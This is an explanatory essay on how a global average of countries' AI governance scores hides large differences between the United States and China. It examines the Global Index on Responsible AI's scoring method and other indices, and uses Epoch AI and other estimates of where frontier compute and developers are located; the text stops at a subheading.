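# Differences between countries in AI governance strength, and what global averages hide

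## What governance strength means and why it matters which country has it

AI governance means the norms, policies, laws, processes and institutions through which societies steer artificial intelligence, from research to everyday use. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) uses the term in roughly this sense. Countries differ a good deal in how tightly they govern AI, but forecasts and scenarios about advanced AI often give the whole world a single value between weak and strong. One argument against doing this is that the most capable systems come from very few countries, so those countries' rules matter far more than the global average.

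### Governance as a scenario axis

Scenario planning is a method for preparing for futures that nobody can forecast with confidence. Planners write several contrasting stories about the future and check how a policy would fare in each. *The Futures Toolkit*, a manual from the UK's Government Office for Science, describes the usual procedure. Participants list the forces that drive change and sort them by importance and certainty. Forces that are both important and uncertain are called "critical uncertainties", and each can become a scenario axis, a line between two opposite outcomes, such as high, steady productivity growth and low, fluctuating growth. Planners can then cross two axes to produce four futures.

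The OECD (2024), a group of mostly rich economies, built four AI scenarios that differ in how much priority "the global governance system" gives to safety and responsibility, and to inclusion and access. Each scenario therefore has a single governance system for the whole world. The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) uses six axes, each scored from 1 to 5, and only the description of "global cooperation" mentions governance. At 1, rivalry over powerful and militarised AI drives conflict. At 5, nations still compete but agree on shared standards. Cooperation is different from governance strength, since two hostile governments could each tightly control their own developers, but this axis also gives the whole world a single score. The earlier edition, *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025), did the same for each of its five futures, and none scored above 3 for cooperation.

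Using a single governance score keeps the number of scenarios manageable. Five axes with two extremes each produce 32 combinations, which the British team cut to 13 before experts voted for the final five. Giving the United States and China separate governance values would add a sixth axis and double the starting number to 64. The stories are often more nuanced than the scores. In "Take-Off", the most dramatic future in the 2026 edition, the United States controls access to the strongest systems and China follows close behind.

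### What makes governance strong

Governance strength, as the term is used from here on, means how far a state can and does bind AI developers. It has four components:

- Rules: legal duties on developers. Tam, in *United States*, gives a Californian example: since January 2026 large developers must publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents.
- Inspection: the ability of officials or independent auditors to look inside a company and test its models, without having to take the company's word.
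- Penalties: fines or other costs for breaking the rules.
- The power to stop a system: legal authority, and the practical means, to halt a training run or shut down a model already in use.

The last of these comes up least often in public debate, though Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) reported in November, in *Policy can still work on short timelines*, that California had proposed emergency shutdowns and independent monitors in laboratories.

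The components depend on one another. *Future Trends in Global AI Governance* (Schiff 2026) treats monitoring and enforcement as one spectrum from minimal to robust, and notes that scholars often think monitoring is ineffective without sufficient incentives or punishments. Inspection doesn't restrain a company that faces no consequences when a breach is found. Adding up component scores can therefore mislead even within a single country. If each of the four components earns up to 25 points, a state with perfect rules and perfect inspection, but no penalties and no power to stop anything, scores 50, the same as a state that is middling on all four.

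Governance strength depends on both what a state can do and what it does. *AI Governance and Geopolitics* (2026), from the Brussels regulation think tank CERRE, defines state control as willingness and ability together, because companies have the same freedom whichever of the two is missing. Willingness and ability can also be separated within one government, as in China. According to *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco*, an article in the Slovenian newspaper Delo, the Chinese state has wide powers over technology companies, but some of its agencies lack technical capacity, while many of the best experts work in institutes with no authority to demand access to a model.

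Frontier developers are companies or institutes that train AI models at or near the highest capability of the time. Some writers define "frontier" by size. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), for example, reserves the term for general-purpose models that use the most training compute yet and may threaten national security. Compute means the specialised chips and data centres used to train and run AI models. Because compute is scarce, expensive and physical, governments can find frontier training more easily than most software projects.

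A host state is a state with legal power over a frontier developer or over the compute it uses. A leading state is a host state whose developers could be first to a new level of capability. At present there are two, the United States and China. A country with an enormous data centre can be a host state without being a leading state, if none of its companies could get to the frontier first. A state's lead is the time by which its best models are ahead of another state's. Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* describes Chinese models as consistently months behind American ones on general benchmarks. Qian also reports asking people in Washington how large a lead would be enough for the United States to slow down, and getting no clear answer.

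### Three worlds with the same average

Take two leading states, A and B, and score their governance strength out of 100. The scores are invented.

| World | State A | State B | Average | Whose developers face strong limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 80 | 20 | 50 | A's only |
| Second | 20 | 80 | 50 | B's only |
| Third | 50 | 50 | 50 | Neither's; both face moderate ones |

A forecast that records only "governance: 50" is the same for all three worlds. Yet they differ in who can build a dangerous system without anyone in a position to prevent it, which is what a reader would most want to know. The first and second worlds have one-sided regulation, meaning that one leading state places binding limits on frontier developers while the other has none of comparable strength. If A has the lead, regulation in the first world restrains the developers closest to new capabilities and leaves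 those behind them free, while in the second world it does the reverse. In the third world, the outcome depends on what the 50 consists of. If neither state has the power to stop a system, developers in both may go unrestrained when it matters, despite the moderate scores.

Adding the rest of the world makes the single value worse, because a global average counts every country's score equally. If there are 200 countries and a leading state goes from 20 to 80, the global average rises by 0.3 points, even though the change would be an upheaval for the industry. If a hundred countries without any frontier developer each gain 20 points, the average rises by 10 points, though perhaps no frontier developer changes anything.

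A compute-weighted average, in which each country counts in proportion to its share of compute, distinguishes these three worlds but can still give very different worlds the same score. Suppose A has three quarters of the world's compute and B has the rest. The three worlds now score 65, 35 and 50. But a world with both states at 65 also scores 65, the same as the very different world with 80 in A and 20 in B. Any single number will have this defect, whatever the weights. The alternative is to replace the world value with a state profile, which gives a separate governance value for each leading state.

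### The argument in steps

1. Few states host frontier development. The Government Office for Science holds that only American or Chinese laboratories have the money, talent, power and infrastructure to reach artificial general intelligence (AI that roughly matches people across cognitive work) within five years. Chatham House, the London institute of international affairs, likewise finds the companies that shape frontier AI overwhelmingly in these two countries.

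2. A state's rules bind mainly what lies within its legal reach. International law gives a state two common grounds for jurisdiction here, which Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, set out: territory, which covers conduct inside its borders or with substantial effects there, and nationality, which covers its own citizens and companies even abroad. Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins, in *Compute North vs. Compute South*, accordingly expect states that host AI compute to be better placed to impose their rules than states that do not. Seen from a country outside the lead, the point is rather deflating. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), on British regulation, warns that overly strict and broad rules in the UK could cost its citizens the benefits of AI without much reducing global risks.

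3. No world authority fills the gap. Chatham House sees little reason for Washington to accept international limits on companies it can regulate at home, and judges that Beijing cannot accept inspections that give outsiders access to confidential model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. President Trump told Asia-Pacific leaders in November 2026 that his country opposes "any form of globalist regulation", according to Hürriyet Daily News' *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’* (2026). For the time being, binding limits have to come from national law.

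4. So a world value can rise while frontier developers remain as free as before.

The last step is a claim about what can happen, and it can hold even when governments are active. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) describes countries and regions strengthening their rules in several ways, with examples from both leading states. Anyone scoring countries from such a list would record progress. But one of the American examples is a set of federal memoranda that clarify the responsibilities of government agencies, and these bind officials, not developers. Inspection can also grow in a country that develops few models. Delo, citing Stanford's AI Index, reports that American developers released 59 notable models in 2025 and British developers released one. Yet the British testing institute has a budget of almost $90 million a year, while its American counterpart has $15 million.

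The governance strength of a leading state is also important and uncertain enough to count as a critical uncertainty on its own. After the American elections of November 2026, Wiblin wrote in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* that an AI bill could probably get the 60 Senate votes needed to overcome a filibuster. Overriding a presidential veto would take 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House, which he considered very hard to reach at present levels of concern. A handful of votes in Congress could therefore change American governance strength a lot while barely changing the global average.

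### Two doubts

The word "mainly" in the second step is open to challenge, because many rules have extraterritorial reach, meaning that they affect conduct outside the state's borders, usually through access to its market or technology. The best-known example is the "Brussels effect", in which companies and governments elsewhere adopt European Union standards. If this happened with AI, strong governance in the EU would restrain developers in California, but Chatham House finds that the effect has yet to materialise in AI. Countries that host data centres may have another way to influence foreign developers. *Can apparent bystanders distinctively shape an outcome?* (2023) points to large American-owned sites in South Africa and to plans by Amazon and Microsoft for more than a gigawatt each in India.

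Much of this reach, however, belongs to the leading states. Richardson and colleagues estimate from public data that American companies operate 48 per cent, by investment value, of 775 existing and planned data centre projects outside the United States. India may have territorial jurisdiction over a data centre while the United States has a claim on the company that runs it. The same study stresses that such a claim is not control, which depends on enforcement power, the company's cooperation and existing agreements. This kind of reach makes American rules matter more, which counts against the critic's objection. The argument weakens only if states outside the lead can bind frontier developers too. Leakage works in the other direction. It is the part of an activity restrained in one state that reappears in states without the restraint. Heavy leakage would mean that even a leading state's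 score overstates what its rules achieve.

The other doubt is that much of the harm from AI arises where people use it, whoever built it. Examples include fraud, biased decisions about loans or jobs, and disinformation before an election. The Government Office for Science noted in its earlier edition that if highly capable open-source systems emerge, laws may need to cover anyone who develops or uses them, as well as the original creators. Once a model is free to download, its home government cannot turn off every copy. For these harms, the rules of Brazil or Kenya matter to people who live there, and an average over many countries is meaningful, though weighting it by population may make it a better measure. The case for state profiles is strongest for dangers that come from building the most capable systems or from being first to have them.

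### What the evidence can show

Country indices score governments against published criteria. They can show how far states differ and how an average hides those differences, but a country may score as highly for publishing a strategy document as for having inspectors with legal powers. Data on where developers and compute are located show which states could impose binding rules on them. Legal texts show which components of governance strength those states have on paper, but not how often officials use them.

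The effects of one leading state acting alone are harder to observe. Formal models can derive them from assumptions about how rivals respond, though they predict the direction of an effect more reliably than its size. Cases in which one government acted alone provide actual figures for leakage and extraterritorial reach, but each comes from a particular industry and period, so applying them to AI takes judgement. Scenarios that rate each leading state separately can show whether separating them changes the outcome, but they give no probabilities. The Government Office for Science, for example, says its scenarios are not predictions and declines to estimate their likelihood.

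## Country governance scores and what their average hides

Several organisations score countries on how they govern AI, so a global average can be measured as well as assumed in a scenario. *Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* (Adams, Adeleke and colleagues, 2026) is part of one of the largest such efforts, run by the Global Center on AI Governance in South Africa. It scored 135 countries and territories out of 100, and the average was about 35. The United States scored 53 and China 44.

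### How the Global Index on Responsible AI works

Researchers in each country looked for evidence of government activity between 1 November 2023 and 30 September 2025. Together they assessed 376 frameworks (laws, strategies, guidelines and similar documents) and 828 government initiatives, such as training programmes and oversight bodies. The index takes a human rights approach, so "responsible AI" covers much more than limits on developers. It has five equally weighted dimensions: inclusion and diversity, ethics and sustainability, labour and skills, trust and safety, and the use of AI in public services.

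Each dimension combines three kinds of evidence, called pillars. Adeleke, Adams and colleagues (2026), in *Global Index on Responsible AI Conceptual Framework and Methodology*, give government policy 60 per cent of the weight and the work of civil society organisations 10 per cent. The other 30 per cent goes to "enabling conditions", which are background facts such as the rule of law, cybersecurity and the affordability of mobile devices. The three pillars contain 37 of the 38 indicators. The remaining indicator records whether the national government itself uses AI in ways that pose an unacceptable risk to rights or democracy, for example through social scoring or mass facial recognition. It acts as a penalty on the final score:

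score = (0.6 × policy + 0.1 × civil society + 0.3 × enabling conditions) × penalty

The penalty multiplies a government's score by 1 if it has no documented misuse, 0.96 for one category of misuse, 0.93 for two, 0.91 for three and 0.90 for four or more. Thirty-five governments lose points this way, including those of the United States, China, the UK, France and Germany. No government can lose more than a tenth of its score, and Adams and colleagues acknowledge that a country engaged in serious violations may still score relatively well.

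A government can earn up to 22 points on each of the 17 policy indicators, with up to 16 for its frameworks and up to 6 for its initiatives. The type of document matters most for frameworks, with 12 points for the top types, 7 for a guideline and 1 for a draft. If a type of document can be either binding or non-binding, the binding version earns one extra point. Frameworks can earn a few more points for breadth, public consultation and implementation plans. The features scored for every framework do not include the size of fines or the power to halt a system. Initiatives of any kind earn two points each, so a training workshop counts as much as a new oversight body. Adams and colleagues found that 70 countries had run training courses or workshops to implement their frameworks, while only 28 had set up independent oversight bodies.

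The final score is therefore only a loose measure of governance strength. A government that made all its non-binding policies binding and changed nothing else would gain at most one point out of 22 on each policy indicator, or about 4.5 on the 100-point scale. Since policy has 60 per cent of the weight, its overall score would rise by less than 3 points.

The policy indicator closest to the dangers of frontier development, "safety and security", makes up 3 per cent of the final score (0.2 × 0.6 × 0.25), because it is one of four policy indicators in one of five dimensions. Oddly, the proportion of a country's electricity that comes from low-carbon sources has the same weight, so in principle a country with plenty of hydroelectric dams could make up for having no AI safety policy. When Adeleke and colleagues left out one indicator at a time, removing low-carbon electricity changed the rankings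 the most.

### The leading states beside the average

| Country | Rank | Overall score | Government policy | Trust and safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | 2 | 72.7 | 73.9 | 79.5 |
| France | 4 | 70.3 | 72.8 | 74.6 |
| Germany | 6 | 69.0 | 72.7 | 76.9 |
| United Kingdom | 7 | 67.3 | 70.7 | 66.0 |
| Spain | 12 | 63.3 | 63.0 | 73.8 |
| United States | 27 | 53.3 | 51.1 | 59.2 |
| China | 42 | 43.6 | 50.9 | 64.2 |
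| Average of 135 | | 35 | 28.1 | 40.1 |

The overall scores include the penalty for government misuse, and the last two columns do not.

The United States and China are fifteen places apart in the ranking, but their scores for government policy are almost identical. Before the penalty, the United States leads by 8.9 points, of which 7.3 come from enabling conditions, 1.5 from civil society and 0.1 from government policy. The enabling conditions include measures of democracy, labour rights and access to public information, which matter to people in both countries but are weak evidence of whether either government could stop a training run. China scores higher on trust and safety.

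The policy scores also show that the index depends little on where frontier developers are. Hungary scores 51.1 for government policy and Nigeria 51.2, about the same as the two leading states, although neither is close to the frontier. That is sensible if the aim is to compare governments' efforts, but the same improvement in all four countries would have very different effects on the companies that build the most capable models.

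Only 26 of the 135 countries score close to the average, between 30 and 40, while 34 score above 50 and 36 score below 20. Scores range from 4 in South Sudan to 75 in Norway. The average is 55 in the Global North and 27 in the Global South, which the index defines as the developed and developing economies in the United Nations classification.

### Counting binding rules

Frameworks covering the reviewed policy areas were binding in 58 per cent of cases in the Global North and 22 per cent in the Global South. These percentages exclude areas with no framework, which make up 79 per cent of possible cases in Africa and 29 per cent in Europe. They therefore understate the difference in legal protection between rich and poor countries.

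Most of the recent growth in binding rules comes from the European Union. In a foreword to the index, Vilas Dhar, president of the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, credits the EU AI Act, the bloc's main law on AI, with roughly two-thirds of the enforceable protections gained since the first edition. The report lists 76 such gains, of which 51 (67 per cent) come from the Act "along with other EU regional regulations". Another 16 were elsewhere in the Global North and nine were in the Global South.

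Those 51 gains come from one set of European rules, which researchers recorded separately for each member state and policy area. This is a fair way to count the places where people have gained protection, but it overstates how many governments independently decided to bind AI developers, because the EU's rules are much closer to a single decision.

The index counts EU law but not American state law, because it covers only frameworks issued by national or federal governments and international rules that are binding at national level. Yet Prabhakar, R S and colleagues (2026), in *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation*, note that the United States has no comprehensive federal AI statute and that many of its binding rules come from state law. California, for example, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, which is one of the few American rules aimed directly at frontier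 AI. That rule adds nothing to the American score because it is state law, and it also took effect after the period the index covers.

Binding frameworks do not always bind developers, either. The United States and Canada together have binding frameworks in 56 per cent of the policy areas reviewed, compared with 46 per cent in Europe, despite Europe's reputation for strict regulation. Rules that governments write for themselves may explain part of the difference. The two countries average 75 out of 100 on public procurement of AI and 69 on disclosing the algorithms that their own agencies use, but only 39 on safety and security, barely above the world average of 34.

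### What it takes to move the average

The global average weights all 135 countries equally, so if one country's score rises by 60 points, the average rises by 60/135, or 0.44 points. The index's table lists 20 of the 27 EU members. If each of those 20 scores rises by 20 points, the average rises by (20 × 20)/135, or about 3 points.

The European rise is much smaller for each country than a 60-point rise in a leading state, but it moves the average about nine times as far, or nearly seven times as far with only 20 members. European rules may affect some frontier developers abroad, but the average does not measure how much. Weighting the average by compute would give the leading state's change far more influence.

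The United States already scores 53, so it couldn't gain 60 points, and even a perfect 100 would raise the global average by only 0.35 points. If the American and Chinese scores both fell to zero, the average would drop by 0.7 points. Removing these two leading states from the table would lower it only from 35.0 to 34.8.

### Compensation and the choice of mean

An arithmetic mean adds the values and divides by how many there are, so a high value can fully make up for a low one. This is called compensation. A geometric mean multiplies the values and takes the nth root, where n is the number of values (the fourth root for four values). It allows only partial compensation, because uneven values lower the result and a single zero makes it zero. The minimum is the lowest value, so it allows no compensation.

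The difference is easy to see with the four components of governance strength. These scores are invented:

| State | Rules | Inspection | Penalties | Power to stop | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Q | 90 | 90 | 10 | 10 | 50 | 30 | 10 |
| R | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 50 | 0 | 0 |

For Q, the product 90 × 90 × 10 × 10 is 810,000, and the fourth root of that is 30.

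The best result to use depends on how the components work together. The geometric mean is probably more accurate for most states, because inspection depends on penalties. The arithmetic mean would be reasonable if each component restrained developers independently, and the minimum makes sense if the absence of any one component leaves developers unrestrained.

Scores from different countries can also be combined in several ways. If one of two leading states scores 80 and the other 20, the arithmetic mean is 50, the geometric mean is 40 and the minimum is 20. The minimum suits a danger that a single unrestrained developer could cause, known in formal models as a weakest-link problem.

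The Global Index on Responsible AI uses arithmetic means throughout, so a country's high score in one area can offset a low score in another. South Africa and Libya have almost the same overall score, 29.7 and 29.2, but South Africa scores only 10.8 for government policy and 62.7 for enabling conditions, while Libya scores about 32 for both. Kosovo scores zero for government policy and still gets 18.6 overall, almost entirely from its enabling conditions.

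### How firm the rankings are

Adeleke and colleagues report an independent statistical audit of the index, which used a tool developed by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. The audit recalculated the rankings in 47 ways. Most used different combinations of weights, type of mean (arithmetic or geometric), and method for putting indicators on a common scale. Five others compared countries by rank alone.

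Ranks changed little at the top and bottom of the table but much more in the middle. Even among the versions with linear scaling, which stay closest to the original method, about a third of countries moved by more than ten places. The published ranges come from a narrower set of 15 versions, all with linear scaling and arithmetic means, after dropping each country's highest and lowest rank. The UK ranks between 6th and 11th, the United States between 21st and 33rd, and China between 40th and 72nd. China could therefore be near the top third of the table or in the bottom half.

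Using geometric means changed the rankings more than almost any other choice, especially when combined with equal weights for the three pillars. This was true even though the auditors softened the effect by adding 50 to every pillar score before taking the mean and subtracting 50 afterwards. With the same adjustment, state R in the table above would have a geometric mean of about 37 instead of zero.

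The published ranges exclude geometric means. Adeleke and colleagues say they wanted ranges that readers could interpret and that fitted the index's assumptions, and that many countries have zeros simply because AI governance is so new. This is reasonable for an index that tracks early progress, since a strict geometric mean would score many governments at zero and hide any differences between them. But the published ranges don't test the assumption that strength in one area can offset weakness in another, which is probably the index's most important assumption for forecasting whether a state could restrain a frontier developer.

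### Why other indices rank the leading states differently

*AI Governance InternationaL Evaluation Index (AGILE Index) 2025* (Zeng, Lu and colleagues, 2025) rates 40 countries on 43 indicators in four pillars: the level of AI development, the governance environment, governance instruments and governance effectiveness. A group of research institutes in Beijing produced the index with funding from Chinese national and city science programmes.

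Among the 14 countries that both editions of the index covered, China rose from second to first, overtaking the United States. Zeng and colleagues attribute this mainly to a more lenient American policy on AI legislation, citing the new administration's repeal of Executive Order 14110 in January 2025. Prabhakar and colleagues explain that the order had directed federal action on AI safety and security. Zeng and colleagues also say that China moved up because its policies were more consistent and stable.

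So the change at the top partly reflects a change in governance. The high positions of both countries are harder to interpret, because one of the four pillars is AI development, which covers research, infrastructure and industry strength. Zeng and colleagues justify this pillar with the principle that governance should match the level of development, but including it means that a country can raise its governance score by building more AI. The effectiveness pillar also covers the openness of models and datasets, where China and the United States together account for more than 70 per cent of the total across the 40 countries. Openness benefits researchers and smaller companies, but it also weakens a government's power to stop a system.

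Readers who are suspicious of a Chinese index that puts China first can compare it with another from China that puts the United States first and China second. China Daily's *Report ranks nation second after US* (2026) describes this ranking of 40 countries by the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance, which has the support of the central and Shanghai governments. The ranking's four dimensions are capability, responsibility, inclusiveness and sustainability, so technical strength again contributes to a country's position. The choice of indicators seems to matter at least as much as the nationality of the people who choose them.

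The Government AI Readiness Index, from the British consultancy Oxford Insights, has the widest coverage, with 195 governments in its 2025 edition. Adeleke and colleagues describe it as a measure of how ready governments are to use AI in the public sector. This is different from control over AI developers. A government could be excellent at using AI in its tax offices but have no authority over any frontier laboratory.

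*Hungary and AI* (2025) reports that the United States came first, Singapore second and Hungary 42nd in the 2022 Oxford Insights index. In the Global Index on Responsible AI, Hungary is 29th and Singapore 40th. The editions are four years apart, but most of the reversal probably comes from differences in what the indexes measure. Singapore has strong digital government and relies heavily on voluntary guidance for companies. Hungary has weaker digital services, but as an EU member it gets credit for binding European rules in ten policy areas.

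Prabhakar and colleagues avoid some of these problems in their comparison of seven countries and the EU. They record computing power, the economy and the AI workforce as background but award no points for them. They also tie every score to a specific legal or policy provision and keep the categories separate, so readers can see where a country is strong or weak. Their framework still covers only what policies provide on paper and does not estimate whether governments enforce them.

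### Where a global average is the right measure

The Global Index on Responsible AI measures what national governments do, which for many purposes is what people need to know. Adams and colleagues say they don't assess the conduct of AI companies, so it would be unfair to criticise the index for failing to measure control over frontier developers. The World Economic Forum's *Turning measurement into momentum so agile governance can keep pace with AI* (2025) similarly argues that the AGILE Index is valuable less for its ranking than for showing gaps, such as good strategy documents with weak enforcement.

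Most governments deal with AI mainly as adopters, as Robert Opp, chief digital officer of the United Nations Development Programme, points out in another foreword to the Global Index. He describes farmers who consult AI advisory services, health workers and teachers who use AI platforms, and officials who bring AI into public services through many ordinary purchases. If an algorithm wrongly stops someone's benefits, that person needs a local official who can explain the decision and a local court that can reverse it.

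National rules outside the leading states can provide real protection. A 2024 Ethiopian law requires employers to tell staff about automated decisions and lets people ask for a human to intervene. The Kyrgyz Republic's digital code gives people the right to object to automated decisions and to appeal to a regulator or court. But only 18 per cent of the countries in the Global Index require public bodies to disclose the algorithms they use, and only 29 per cent have frameworks that protect workers from AI-related harms.

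For problems like these, an average over countries shows how well governments are doing in general, which is useful to a development agency or a United Nations body. It also captures progress that a measure focused on the frontier would miss. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), more than half of the national AI strategies adopted in 2024 came from emerging economies. An average weighted by compute would barely change even if all of those strategies improved public services.

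For measuring how well rules protect people, though, weighting countries by population makes more sense. A simple mean gives Antigua and Barbuda the same weight as India. Weighting by population would almost certainly raise the average above 35, because India, China, the United States, Indonesia, Pakistan, Nigeria and Brazil all score above 35.

Any average hides the people with the least protection, and a count of countries is often clearer. With their own data, Adams and colleagues preferred to report that 55 countries have a framework on children's rights in AI, which a reader can understand immediately, rather than that the average score on the subject is 28. Counts are also better for comparisons over time, because the scoring method changed so much between editions that Adeleke and colleagues advise against comparing overall scores. A forecaster therefore cannot use the two published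 averages to show that the world's governance has improved or declined.

Some harms from use depend partly on decisions at the frontier. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of sexual images of children. Whether a model can produce them depends on its training data and safety tuning, but the images can appear wherever people have access to the model. A government far from the developer can punish the person who makes such an image, but has much less influence over whether the model can make it.

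Schwab and colleagues examined 19 countries and the EU, none of which hosts a frontier developer by their definition. Sixteen of the 20 have provisions in at least three of four areas: risk assessment, evaluation, prohibitions and incident reporting. These provisions would considerably raise their scores on an index that counted policies. But only 22 per cent of the provisions are in binding law, and almost none of the bodies that evaluate models can act on what they find. Outside the EU, none of these governments legally requires model developers to have their models evaluated.

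## Where frontier developers and compute are located

Weighting countries by compute requires estimates of how much each country has. Most public estimates come from Epoch AI, a research institute in San Francisco that tracks AI chips, data centres and model capabilities. The percentages vary with how Epoch counts compute, but under every method the United States has most of it and China is a distant second.

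### Counting the world's compute

In May 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the United States had about three-quarters of the world's GPU cluster performance and China had 15 per cent. GPUs are the chips that do most AI computing, and a cluster is a large group of them working together. The estimate is widely repeated, but *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), the paper behind it, gives these figures as shares of its own dataset, which covers only about 10 to 20 per cent of the world's cluster performance.

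The missing clusters may be distributed differently across countries from the known ones. The Federal Reserve (2026), which used the same data, treats the Chinese figures as lower bounds because coverage is limited and China's computing infrastructure is opaque. If the dataset included Chinese clusters half as often as others, China's true share would be 26 per cent and the American share 65 per cent.

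Figures for the European Union are scarce. A chart in *Relative AI Computational Power* (2026), by the Japanese bank MUFG, cites Epoch AI and the Federal Reserve and puts the EU's share of AI computing power at less than 5 per cent and that of all other countries at 5 per cent. Germany and France, like Japan, used to be leaders in scientific supercomputing but have only a marginal role in AI clusters.

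Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* avoids having to find clusters by estimating how many chips Nvidia and other makers have sold, then assigning them to buyers using company disclosures, analysts' estimates and press reports. It measures compute in H100-equivalents, dividing a chip's peak speed on 8-bit calculations by that of Nvidia's H100. A million of Google's TPUv7 chips, for example, count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned an estimated 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024.

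American companies own that 71 per cent, but not all of it is in the United States, because they often build abroad. The data also leave out chips smuggled into China. According to a separate estimate listed in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, smugglers had moved between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. The median estimate, 660,000, would be roughly a third of all Chinese compute.

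In the newest data, updated on 12 November 2026, Epoch AI estimates from customs and production records that 72 per cent of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, including chips that China makes itself. Customs records are useful because companies package almost all advanced AI chips in Taiwan, as 何 (2026) explains in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*. China received 18 per cent of the chips by number, according to Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, an investment newsletter that reports the same data, but its share of computing power is much lower because many of those chips are weaker models. Smuggled chips are hard to see in customs records, so China's true share may be somewhat higher.

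The newsletter ChinaTalk published two higher estimates, reached by different methods. One of its analysts added up chip shipments, smuggling, domestic production and access to Western cloud services, and got about 2.7 million H100-equivalents. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimated how much compute China's chatbots, recommendation systems, surveillance and training runs would need, and got 2.8 million. Either figure is about 14 per cent of the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents that chip makers had sold worldwide by the end of 2025. The agreement between the two estimates is weaker evidence than it looks, because the second depends heavily on the assumption that only 20 per cent of China's chips are in use at any moment. Changing that assumption by one percentage point moves the total by about 186,000.

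### One Chinese data centre from above

Epoch AI also studies individual sites, and in November 2026 it published a report on Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia. According to Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips*, analysts measured the cooling equipment in satellite images, worked out how much heat it could remove and inferred the site's electrical power. They checked that figure against the site's substation and backup generators, and used Huawei's sales to estimate which chips were inside.

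Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* puts the site at 81,000 H100-equivalents in August 2026, up from 19,000 in June 2025, and projects 141,000 for early 2028. The August 2026 figure is only 7 per cent of the capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee and the largest AI data centre in the world. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* estimates that a larger site in Inner Mongolia, possibly used by TikTok's owner ByteDance, has 123,000 H100-equivalents, about a tenth of Colossus 2's capacity.

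China looks much closer to the United States when analysts measure data-centre power instead of counting chips. *Kína elképesztő tempót diktál az AI-versenyben* (2026), an article in the Hungarian newspaper Világgazdaság, cites figures from the research firm SemiAnalysis that put data-centre capacity at 24 gigawatts in China and 56 in the United States. On that measure, China has 43 per cent as much capacity as the United States, whereas the import data imply 14 per cent and the cluster data 20 per cent.

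Chip efficiency may explain most of the difference. Xataka, also citing SemiAnalysis, reports that Nvidia's latest chips do about 2.5 times as much computing per unit of power as Chinese ones. Dividing 43 per cent by 2.5 gives 17 per cent, which is between the other two estimates. This calculation is crude because many American data centres use older chips, but it suggests that China's compute is limited more by chips than by buildings or power. About 50 gigawatts of additional Chinese capacity is under construction or announced.

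### Where frontier models come from

Frontier developers are even more concentrated than chips. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from many tests into one score for each model. In an analysis from around the start of 2026, Epoch AI found that every model at the frontier of this index since 2023 came from the United States. Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months.

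An October 2026 study by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, gives a similar estimate of the American lead over China, about 6.5 months. According to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*, the same study estimates that the United States has about 16 times as much compute for training. Heffernan (2026) adds in the market commentary *United States vs China* that an advantage of this size would normally imply a lead of about 13 months. The study attributes the smaller lead to distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. China has rejected American accusations that its developers do this maliciously. If the study is right, the lead depends partly on how easily Chinese developers can query American models, so it could grow without any change in compute.

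Other measures make the lead look smaller or larger. Heffernan reports that in March 2026 the top American model scored 1,503 and the top Chinese model 1,464 on Arena, a website where people compare answers from two models and vote for the better one. A 39-point difference means that the American model would win about 56 of every 100 comparisons between the two. But American and British testers found that Kimi K3, a leading Chinese model from Moonshot AI, was significantly weaker than the latest American models in cyber capabilities. For a government worried about cyberattacks, that result matters more than Arena scores.

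The American lead over China in AI models is different from the gap between closed models, whose developers keep the weights private, and open models, whose weights anyone can download. The two are easy to confuse because the leading American models are mostly closed and many of the best Chinese models are open. If an American company released the weights of its best model, the gap between closed and open models would shrink immediately, but the American lead would not change. The gap between closed and open models matters because it shows how soon capabilities similar to those of the best closed models will be available to people whom no single state can control.

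### Four locations for one AI system

Assigning compute to a country is harder than the percentages suggest, because the developer's headquarters, the data centre, the owner of the chips and the maker of the chips can all be in different states. Each gives its state a different kind of influence:

- The state where the developer has its headquarters can make rules for the company and its staff.
- The state where the data centre stands can inspect it or cut off its power.
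- The state that is home to the chips' owner can tell that owner to stop renting them to a particular customer.
- The state that is home to the chip maker can restrict new deliveries, but has less influence over chips already installed.

AI developers and the compute they use commonly have different owners, even within one country. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their compute from cloud companies. Josh You reports in Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) that Anthropic has agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a data centre of about 300,000 H100-equivalents, from its competitor xAI.

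Chip makers are the most concentrated of the four. An Oxford study, reported in Mreža's *Globalna AI računalna središta*, found AI data centres in 33 countries, 24 of which had compute suitable for training advanced models. American companies made more than 95 per cent of the chips. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4 per cent as much compute as Nvidia in 2026. Nvidia designs its chips in the United States but relies on factories in Taiwan, so "maker" can refer to either place.

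#### An American company's data centre in Abu Dhabi

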